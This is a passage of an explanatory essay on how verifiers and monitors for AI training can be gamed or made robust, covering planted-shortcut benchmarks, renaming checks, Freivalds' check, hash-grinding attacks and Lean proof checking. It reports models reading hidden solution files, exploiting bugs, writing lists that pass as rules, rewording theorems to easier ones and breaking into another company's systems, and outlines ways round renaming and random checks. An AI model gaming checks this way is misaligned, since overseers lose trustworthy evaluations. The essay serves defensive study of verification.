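This removes the need for another monitor to give each monitor a reason to work, but each monitor may still be unable to detect some kinds of misconduct. Suppose a waiter takes cash for a meal and never writes a bill. The till and the bills still match, so Bob finds nothing however carefully he counts. Ann can't test Bob on this kind of theft unless she has thought of it. In a similar example from Rahman, a worker can play solitaire instead of working and the monitor's evidence looks the same either way, so no payment to the monitor can prevent it.

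The contract can also punish Bob for reporting a real theft. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann doesn't, Bob's honest report counts as a mismatch and he loses his pay. In Rahman's model the threat of detection prevents such thefts, but a real owner would want to investigate a mismatch before refusing to pay.

Two other limits are the size of the payments and the risk of collusion. If Ann takes money on only 1% of nights, the reward for reporting it has to exceed $900. And if someone who knows about her plan tells Bob, he can collect his pay without counting anything, as Rahman acknowledges. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studies guardians who watch one another in a chain, and finds that monitoring is impossible if they have no ethical motives, any two neighbors can strike corrupt bargains, and rewards and punishments are limited. The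 Gujarat reforms probably did better because a factory couldn't choose its auditor or know when an engineer would come, which makes a bargain harder to arrange.

### Planted shortcuts

AI researchers have begun to plant violations too, mostly to test the agent rather than its monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added shortcuts to 21 text games, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. A program records each use of a shortcut, so no person or AI judge has to interpret what the agent did. The 12 models tested took a shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average. How often a model used one kind of shortcut poorly predicted how often it used another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs.

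Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded every access to those files. They gave agents either no warning, a general request to avoid unintended solutions, or an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table shows how often agents opened the files in each case.

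| Model | No warning | General warning | Explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic case, because a developer who knew about a particular leak would simply close it.

The first column is hard to interpret as a rate of gaming. A notice in the folder identified its contents as reference solutions and tests, but didn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full solution, reported this to the user and offered to redo the work without it. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the user wanted. Even the explicit ban was open to interpretation. GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder and reasoned that the ban covered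 only reading them.

Automatic recording is nearly certain to detect the use of planted shortcuts, but it does not detect others, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. Four of the models gamed 78–100% of the tasks in a benchmark where the tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2% in the EvilGenie programming benchmark. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three, but it gamed tasks in the first benchmark least often.

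Planted shortcuts could also serve Ann's purpose. A developer could give a monitor the records of these runs, where the developer already knows the answer, and reward it for reporting correctly. This would show whether the monitor looks carefully for copied solutions, but not whether it would recognize a trick nobody had planted.

### Appeals, archives and rare audits

In August 2026, Beren Millidge combined several of these ideas in a speculative design for reinforcement learning. The design starts by giving agents a right of appeal, because an agent that finds a task impossible can normally only fail or game the check. In the example with a reward of 100, an agent that fails gets nothing, while one that games the check trades 5 for a chance at the 100. Deterring it takes a 95% chance of detection without a penalty, or about 10.6% with a penalty of 800. Both figures are roughly double what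 is needed when the task is possible. Millidge believes that impossible tasks contributed to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because the models' environment was missing files they needed.

To discourage frivolous appeals, Millidge would require evidence that someone can check, such as proof that a file is missing. The agent would also state the probability that its appeal will succeed and receive a Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. If an appeal has a 30% chance, stating 30% gives an average score of 0.21 and stating 90% gives 0.57, so exaggerating worsens the agent's expected score. Millidge would also make some tasks impossible on purpose to see whether the agent appeals, much as Ann tests Bob.

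The verifiers in this design keep an archive of past gaming and write new tests based on it. The agent never sees the archive, and it faces a random selection of verifiers with different training, so that it can't adapt to just one. After each task, the agent also gets a separate reward for accurately confessing any gaming. If the confession conflicts with the verifier's finding, a slower verifier that uses more compute decides, and the hardest cases go to a person. If neither the agent nor the verifier reports gaming, the case normally passes, but the slower verifier still examines a few such cases at random.

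These rare audits may be more useful for finding tricks than for deterring them. Suppose 5,000 of the 500,000 responses in a training run use a trick that fools the ordinary verifier. An audit of 1% of all responses would examine about 50 of them, and an auditor who recognizes half would catch about 25. Each use of the trick therefore has a 0.5% chance of being caught, and in the earlier example, deterring gaming at that rate would take a penalty of 8,900. But a single catch is enough to add the trick to the archive, and the ordinary verifier can then look for it in every response. This works only if a check that takes little compute can recognize the trick once someone has described it.

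Millidge concedes that the expensive verifier can be wrong too, and that an agent could still find a way past the whole system. Millidge sees the underlying problem as a lack of information about what people want. An agent in training can get a verdict on every attempt, but a verifier's information about people's intentions comes from a limited number of examples that people have labeled. Some cases, like Claude's use of the test file, have no right answer until someone decides what the task was for.

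That shortage doesn't explain every failure. Millidge points out that in the Hugging Face incident, any sensible judge would have known that breaking into another company's systems was wrong, but the reward didn't reflect that judgment. He therefore thinks developers could reduce gaming a great deal before they reach the deeper limit.

The aim is to make gaming much harder than doing the task properly, not to make it impossible. Gaming may not stay harder as models improve. More capable agents spot tricks more easily, but they also find the honest work easier, as the SpecBench results suggest. Millidge expects that enough optimization pressure would eventually get past any such barriers.

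## Randomly renamed objects: a check that removed one kind of gaming

Ann can test Bob only on the kinds of theft she has thought of. But sometimes a checker can rule out a whole kind of gaming, including versions nobody has thought of, by changing something that shouldn't affect a correct answer and checking the answer again. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* by renaming toy trains.

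The trains come from SLR-Bench, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles introduced in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). Each puzzle describes some trains, half eastbound and half westbound. The model has to write a rule in the programming language Prolog that identifies the eastbound trains. The easiest puzzles have two trains and a true rule with one condition, and the hardest have 32 trains and a true rule with five.

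### A rule and a list

In the study's small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. Here are two possible answers:

- **Rule:** a train goes east if it has a red car.
- **List:** train0 goes east.

Both answers pass the ordinary verifier, which runs an answer on the given trains and checks that it picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one. The verifier can't compare the answer with the text of the true rule, because there are many ways to write the same rule. But the list clearly doesn't follow the instructions, which call for a minimal rule that captures a pattern in the trains' attributes.

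After the model has given its final answer, the check renames every train and car, so that train0 might become t1, but leaves colors and other attributes unchanged. The rule still works on the renamed trains, but the list fails because it mentions a train0 that no longer exists. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails afterwards.

This is an invariance check, which tests whether an answer still holds after a change that shouldn't matter. It requires knowing only that names are irrelevant, not what the true rule is. That knowledge comes from outside the old verifier, as Moya and colleagues' proof requires. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses the same idea to find the opposite error, in which a verifier rejects a correct answer. It changes a correct answer in ways that keep it correct, so a verifier that rejects the new version has made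 a mistake, and no person has to judge the case.

### Which models wrote lists

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to each model. Those that they classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, produced no shortcuts at all. GPT-5 Mini produced 0, 32 and 84 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. (The study's detailed counts differ from some of these totals by one.)

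Adding the shortcuts to the real rules gives the score that the ordinary verifier would have awarded:

| Model | Real rules | Shortcuts | Ordinary verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 0.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 79.5% | 8.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 67.8% | 3.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 54.8% | 0% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47.0% | 36.8% | 83.8% |
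| GPT-4.5 | 41.2% | 0% | 41.2% |

The ordinary verifier would have ranked GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, above GPT-5. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, it would have scored Nano at about 77% and GPT-5 at about 50%, although Nano found a real rule for only 3% of those puzzles.

Nano also accounts for almost three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the totals for easier and harder levels mostly reflect one model. But GPT-5 Mini shows the same pattern. At high effort, all but one of its shortcuts were in the harder half.

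Some answers just listed trains. Others were phrased as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it contains car0_1 or car1_1 or car2_1", where each car belongs to one particular train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have created pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that these lists were phrased as rules because the puzzle asks for a rule.

The evidence linking shortcuts to RLVR is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models, so the researchers had to assume which ones had RLVR. The Ministral models wrote valid Prolog on only 47–61% of the puzzles, which gave them fewer chances to pass with a list, but the GPT-4 models wrote valid Prolog every time and still produced no shortcuts. Two OLMo-3 models that did have RLVR also produced none, while OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, produced 13 shortcuts.

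Later results make the pattern less regular. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which the researchers' laboratory maintains, lists 140 shortcuts for o3 Mini but none for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and many other reasoning models. More reasoning didn't always lead to more shortcuts either. GPT-OSS 120B produced 4 at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. It also found more real rules at high effort. Perhaps a model needs only a little extra reasoning to think of using the list, but much more to find the rule.

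### Training with each verifier

Finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy got its reward from the ordinary verifier and the other from the renaming verifier. Training was otherwise identical, and the researchers scored both copies with both verifiers throughout.

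For the copy trained on the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renaming score leveled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, on a scale with a maximum of 10. For the copy trained on the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

This is good evidence that the ordinary verifier caused the shortcuts, since only the verifier differed. But the researchers did only one run with each verifier, on one small model and one kind of puzzle, and they say they don't know how far the result extends to other kinds of reasoning.

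The near-zero gap means that the model didn't learn to rely on names, but it still may not have learned to find real rules, because any trick that works without names would raise both scores equally.

The laboratory has since changed the benchmark. According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the dataset now includes both verifiers and uses the renaming one as the main validation program.

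### Describing a train instead of naming it

The regress argument predicts that a trick of this sort exists, and one is easy to construct. Suppose a puzzle has these two trains:

| Train | Color of its only car | Length | Walls | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | Red | Long | Full | East |
| train1 | Blue | Long | Full | West |

The true rule is that a train with a red car goes east. A model could instead answer that a train goes east if it has a long, red car with full walls. That answer is a one-entry list that identifies train0 by its description rather than its name. It passes the check because renaming doesn't change colors, lengths or walls. With more eastbound trains, the model could describe each one and join the descriptions with "or".

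Writing such a list takes more work than writing names. The hardest puzzles have 16 eastbound trains, each with several cars and many attributes, and the descriptions mustn't fit any westbound train. But a model can mostly copy the descriptions from the puzzle, which is much easier than finding a hidden rule with five conditions. Helff and colleagues didn't report whether any model did this.

A check with new trains would catch it. Suppose the checker adds a third train, whose only car is red and short and has railings for walls. By the true rule it goes east, but it doesn't match the description, so the answer fails. If half of all new trains go east and the listed descriptions fit almost none of them, the list mislabels roughly half of them. It would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of labeling 20 new trains all correctly.

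Testing on new trains is much worse at catching a rule that is nearly right. A rule that mislabels 1% of trains has an 82% chance of passing a test on 20. The check can also reject honest work. "A train goes east if it has no blue car" fits both trains in the table, and nothing in the puzzle rules it out, but it mislabels a green train that goes west.

Another option is to limit the rule's length. *ReaComp* (2026), which has language models write programs that solve such puzzles, allows conditions to be joined only by "and" and prefers rules with the fewest conditions. The ban on "or" excludes long lists of descriptions, and a limit of one condition would exclude the description of train0, which has three.

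A length limit misses short rules that fit by coincidence. If train1's car were short, "has a long car" would pass with a single condition even though the true rule doesn't involve car length. The limit also has to allow the longest true rule, and if that rule has five conditions, the three-condition description passes too.

The two checks work better together, because new trains will usually expose a coincidence. Most faulty rules that still pass after renaming, new trains and a length limit are wrong about rare trains, and a checker can calculate how many new trains it takes to make a given error rate unlikely. The regress nearly stops in this puzzle because a computer made up the true rule and can use it to label as many new trains as anyone wants. Someone who asks a model to find the pattern in real medical records has no true rule for labeling new patients and has to wait to see what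 happens to them.

### Freivalds' algorithm

For some problems, a random check can cover every possible wrong answer, not just one kind. A standard example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 method for checking matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. To find the entry in a given row and column of the product AB, one multiplies each number in that row of A by the matching number in that column of B and adds the results.

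Suppose someone claims that the product of A and B is C. The checker does the following:

1. Toss a coin for each column of C and write the results as a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two results are the same, and reject if they differ.

This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the method taught in school needs a billion multiplications, while one round of the check needs about three million.

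In a small example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the claimed C has a 9 in place of the 8. Two coins can fall in four equally likely ways:

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Reject |
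| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Reject |

The check catches the error half the time. A correct C always passes, and a wrong C of any size passes at most half the time. UIUC's *Freivalds Trick and Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2019) gives a short proof. With every other coin fixed, changing the coin for any wrong entry's column from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, in that entry's row, by exactly the size of the error. The difference therefore can't be zero for both values of the coin, so at least one of them exposes the error.

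If each round uses new coin flips, a wrong C passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. After 20 rounds, this bound is less than one in a million.

### Why greater ability doesn't help

A cheater can choose which coin flips expose the error. If the second row of C is (11, 7) instead of (10, 8), the two errors cancel when both coins come up 1. But the check now catches C at (1, 0), where the first cheat got through, so the chance of passing is still one half. The proof applies to every wrong matrix, no matter how the cheater found it. Lecture slides from Georgetown University state that such protocols must catch a false claim with high probability even if the cheater has unlimited computing power.

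Testing a verifier on examples gives no such guarantee. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, the stricter verifiers accepted none of the wrong answers that the researcher generated, but the paper notes that this doesn't mean they would reject every wrong answer.

The guarantee also changes what training can learn. If a fixed check accepts a wrong answer, it will accept it every time, so training can make that answer more common. With Freivalds' check, a wrong answer passes only because of the random draw, and it faces a new draw next time. If a model submits 500,000 wrong products during training and each goes through 20 rounds, the expected number that pass is at most about 0.5, and repeating one that passed would be no better than submitting any other wrong product. For any given draw, the check still differs from the substance somewhere, consistent with the regress argument. But the difference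 moves with every draw, so the optimizer can't find it and exploit it.

Randomness alone doesn't achieve this. If the checker recalculated 20 randomly chosen entries of a matrix with a million entries, it would almost always miss a single wrong entry. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) calculate the same kind of risk for a company that runs a large language model for its customers. Their system divides the model's computation into parts and checks a random selection. In their largest test, it checked 3 of 161 parts, so if one part were faulty, the system would have less than a 2% chance of selecting it. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to reach a 95% chance of finding it.

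Freivalds' check does better because each result combines all the entries in a row, so one wrong entry affects half of all possible draws. Polynomials can spread an error even further. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. If they have degree 100 and the checker compares them at a random point out of a million, it will miss the difference with probability at most 1 in 10,000. This is why many cryptographic methods for checking long computations turn them into polynomials.

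### When randomness gives a guarantee

The guarantee depends on an exact definition of a correct answer. A and B determine their product, but no formula determines whether a transaction has a real business purpose or whether medical advice is good. Even an exact definition may not match what people want. Lim and Yong check a version of each language model that uses simplified arithmetic. For one small model, that version chose the same next token as the original only about 85% of the time, and a valid proof about the simplified version does not verify the original's choice in the remaining cases.

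The agent must also commit to its answer before the checker draws anything. Someone who knows in advance that both coins will come up 1 can submit the matrix with (11, 7) and pass every time. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares commitment to a student locking 100 homework answers in separate boxes before the professor draws ten numbers from a hat. The student can't change an answer after learning which boxes the professor will open.

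It also matters whether the model sees the trains before answering. Suppose a rule is wrong about 30% of trains. If the checker draws 32 trains after the model has answered, the rule has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of fitting them all. If the model sees the 32 trains first and can search through 10,000 such rules, the chance that at least one fits all of them could be as high as 11%.

Finally, the agent must have no way to predict or influence the draw. This is hard to arrange when no trusted party is available to make it. Many systems compute the "random" choices from the committed answer with a hash function, which turns any data into a short, random-looking number. The cheater can then compute the choices too, and keep changing the wrong answer until the choices are favorable. Lim and Yong found that one such attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a small model. At that speed, getting past a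 check with a one-in-a-million error rate would take less than four hours on average. Greater ability now helps the cheater, because a faster computer can make more attempts in the same time. Lim and Yong's remedy is to record exactly one answer for each request and only then take the random numbers from an outside source.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found a worse problem, which doesn't require luck. They attacked a widely used kind of proof system by constructing a program that computes the hash function, works out which steps the verifier will inspect, and makes those steps look right. The verifier then accepts a false claim about the program's output. The attack can be adapted to any hash function. Quanta Magazine reports that one company quickly patched its system, and that two proposed defenses require the program to be simpler than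 the hash function, so that the program can't contain it. Not every application can meet that requirement. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), which analyzes a proof system of the same family, proves its guarantee only for truly random choices and does not cover hash functions.

The renaming check could fail in a similar way. In the leaderboard's example, train0 becomes iso_t0. If the new names always follow this pattern, a list that includes both train0 and iso_t0 would pass before and after the renaming. A model in training never sees the new names, so it would have to guess the pattern, but a later model might read it on a public web page. Long random names, drawn separately for each answer, would solve this.

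Those names still have to come from a computer that the agent can't reach. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's database to get test solutions, and an agent that can do that might also be able to read a checker's random numbers before it commits to an answer.

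## Computer-checked proofs: exact checks and the statements they depend on

Freivalds' check leaves a small chance of error and needs random numbers that the agent can't read. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, needs no secrets. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

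A Lean user first writes a formal statement, which is the claim in Lean's own language, and then a proof in the same language. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that a large program, the elaborator, translates what the person or AI wrote into a minimal language, and a small program, the kernel, checks the translation step by step.

In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair (p, q), in which p proves P and q proves Q. A proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that takes any such pair and returns (q, p). The kernel checks that the first item returned proves Q and that the second proves P. It would reject a function that returned (p, q), because p is a proof of P and the statement requires a proof of Q in that place. Proofs of hard theorems have far more steps, but the kernel checks them in the same mechanical way. They can also cite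 Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that the kernel has already checked.

### More search finds more proofs

With many of the earlier checks, an agent that tried more answers was more likely to find one that passed without the substance. If the kernel works correctly, it accepts only proofs of the formal statement, so an agent can't get anything else accepted by making more attempts or by knowing every line of the kernel's code. More attempts only make the agent more likely to find a proof, if one exists. If the statement is false and Lean's logic is consistent, no number of attempts will succeed.

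Computer proof checking is a counterexample to the premise that every check differs somewhere from the substance, provided that the substance is a proof of the exact formal statement being checked. It is also a counterexample to the claim that no fixed check works against an ever stronger optimizer. But the kernel, the program that checks the proof, can have bugs, and the formal statement may not be what people meant.

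### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel wrongly accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the conjecture and its opposite. Three days later another programmer reduced the trick to a few lines and reported it, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour.

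Lean users can recheck a proof with an independent kernel, and the main one, nanoda, should have rejected the disproof. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted it, because of a different bug that its developers had just fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported that part of the code.

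As with panels of model judges, extra checkers help only if their errors differ. Unlike a model judge, a kernel has an exact specification, so once someone finds a bug, no one disputes what the repaired program should do. Developers can even prove that a kernel has no such bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof guarantees that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction.

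The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, that the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof correctly, and that the software that turns con-leche into a running program works. To reduce the risk from that software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. This helps because a bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to exist in the other's.

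Checking the checker eventually requires an assumption, because a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). But mathematicians have relied on set theory for about a century, and an agent can't make it inconsistent by searching harder.

When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. That is reassuring about past proofs, but Breitner also notes that AI models have become very good at finding such bugs.

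### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the week before in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean.

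| Question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement |
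| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it |

The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. This precaution is sensible because the on-screen signs of a correct proof are easier to fake than the kernel's result. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in how Lean cuts up text to make a nonsensical proof appear with the check marks of a correct one. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

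The first row of the table matters most for the regress argument. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could make the problem easier by rewording it.

The certificate shows only whether the hypothesis is true. Someone who wants to know why still needs an explanation, which the kernel doesn't test for.

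### OpenAI's manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as noted in the Xena post, so the withdrawals aren't a failure of formal checking. They are also only weak evidence in its favor. If Lean code made no difference to the risk of error, three randomly chosen manuscripts would all lack it about 17% of the time (0.55³). These three shared one mistake, so they are closer to a single case, for which the probability is 55%. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the formal proofs.

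A manuscript with Lean code doesn't necessarily have a formal proof of its main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary, which Buzzard still considers an impressive result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" would have been relying on a surface form.

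### A correct proof of the wrong statement

An error in a formal statement can make a problem trivial. For example, the problem might be to prove that for every positive number ε, there is a whole number n such that 1/n is less than ε. The intended proof picks a large n, such as n = 1,001 for ε = 0.001.

In Lean, however, division always has to return something, and by convention 1/0 is 0. If the formal statement lets n be any natural number, which in Lean includes zero, there is a much shorter proof:

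1. Choose n = 0.
2. Then 1/n is 0, by Lean's convention.
3. Since ε is positive, 0 is less than ε.

The kernel correctly accepts this. Lean's convention doesn't cause a contradiction, because rules such as "x/x = 1" apply only when x isn't zero. The mistake is in the statement, which should have required n to be at least 1.

The Xena post gives an example that goes wrong in the other direction. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone forgets the word "positive", the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An agent that has to prove it will fail, which at least alerts people to a problem. But an agent that may either prove or disprove the statement can disprove it in one line without refuting Fermat's actual theorem.

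Similar things have happened by accident. In February 2026 a benchmark's developer, Austin Hatfield, was puzzled that Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small model, had apparently solved an open problem. Other users explained in a Lean community (2026) discussion that the formal problem was a known, trivial bound with the wrong label. Hatfield withdrew the claim, although the model had correctly proved the statement it was given.

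Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models may rewrite a question into one easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. This is gaming in the ordinary sense, even if unintentional, and a perfect kernel can't prevent it.

Experts can also disagree about whether a theorem answers a famous question. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its work included a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory is a simplified version of the physics of forces between particles, and proving its existence is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence, which doesn't count under the problem's official description without further properties. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*,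 the logic of OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids is flawless, but mathematicians are debating whether it answers the original question.

### Checking a statement

A program can check a proof by comparing two formal texts, the proof and the statement it is supposed to prove, but checking the statement itself means comparing a formal text with what somebody meant. The Lean language reference states that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended one.

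The usual safeguard is to have someone other than the prover set the statement to be proved. A tool called comparator takes one file with the intended statement and another with the proposed solution. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an accepted solution proves the same statement, passes the kernel and uses only axioms on a permitted list. The list is necessary because Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an agent could add the desired theorem as an axiom. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The documentation also says not to compile the solution beforehand, since its code might alter the file with the intended statement.

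Comparator can't detect a mistake in the intended statement, so a person still has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. That was feasible for the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement uses well-known definitions from Mathlib. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. In the formal proof that the company Axiom recently produced, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib and written by AI. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the key ones carefully.

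Buzzard thinks the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition on the list described the wrong group, a real simple group would probably be missing, so the statement would be false and have no proof. But the proof is no evidence against an error that makes the theorem too easy. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite group, the classification would be trivially true.

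People can look for such errors by trying extreme cases like zero, or by proving that a definition has the consequences it should have. No set of these tests is complete, so the regress continues, but it is less serious when experts write a short statement in advance, because that statement doesn't change while an AI searches for a proof. If the same AI writes both the statement and the proof, and gets a reward whenever the kernel accepts the proof, training will favor statements that are easy to prove.

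The essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* proposes a wager that within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. The flaw could be a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can tell for every program whether it sorts lists correctly. The Qwen Team cites the theorem as a reason to expect imperfect verifiers for software. To see why no such procedure can exist, suppose one did. Take any program P, and write a program Q that first runs P and then sorts its input list. Q sorts correctly if P eventually stops, but never reaches the sorting if P runs forever. Applying the procedure to Q would therefore determine whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

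The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows a sound checker, which is right whenever it accepts a program and errs only by rejecting correct programs. For example, a checker can require each program to come with a proof that it sorts correctly, and reject any program without a valid proof. It then only has to check the proof, without working out whether the program is correct.

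Some of those rejections are unavoidable. For example, a program could go through all possible Lean proofs and crash if it finds a proof of a contradiction. If Lean's logic is consistent, the program never crashes, but by Gödel's theorem Lean can't prove this. Programs like that rarely matter in practice, and good work is far more often rejected because nobody has written the proof.

Rejecting every manuscript without Lean code would have kept the three with the sign error out of OpenAI's release, along with about 390 others. Many of those are probably correct, although OpenAI warned that some may also contain errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

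De Moura told Superinteressante that proving software free of bugs once cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI is quickly making such proofs easier to produce. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work, while Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. A more capable agent can prove more of its correct work, so false rejections become less common. Greater ability therefore makes this check more useful, though it tends to make checks that miss some kinds of flaws less effective.

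### Which software has an exact specification

A proof about software needs a specification, which plays the same role as the statement of a theorem. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a kernel would accept the proof. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

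With that addition, no program can pass without sorting, and the proof covers every possible list. The fake compiler in SpecBench could pass nearly all the visible tests by looking up stored outputs, because the number of tests was limited, but no one could have proved that it translates every C program correctly.

Exact specifications are easiest to write when a formula or standard already defines the right result. Lean's official timeline includes verified cryptographic code from Microsoft in July 2026. Mehta mentions in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that engineers use formal verification on chip designs and that researchers in France have used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A specification can also cover just one important property of a larger program, such as never showing one customer's records to another.

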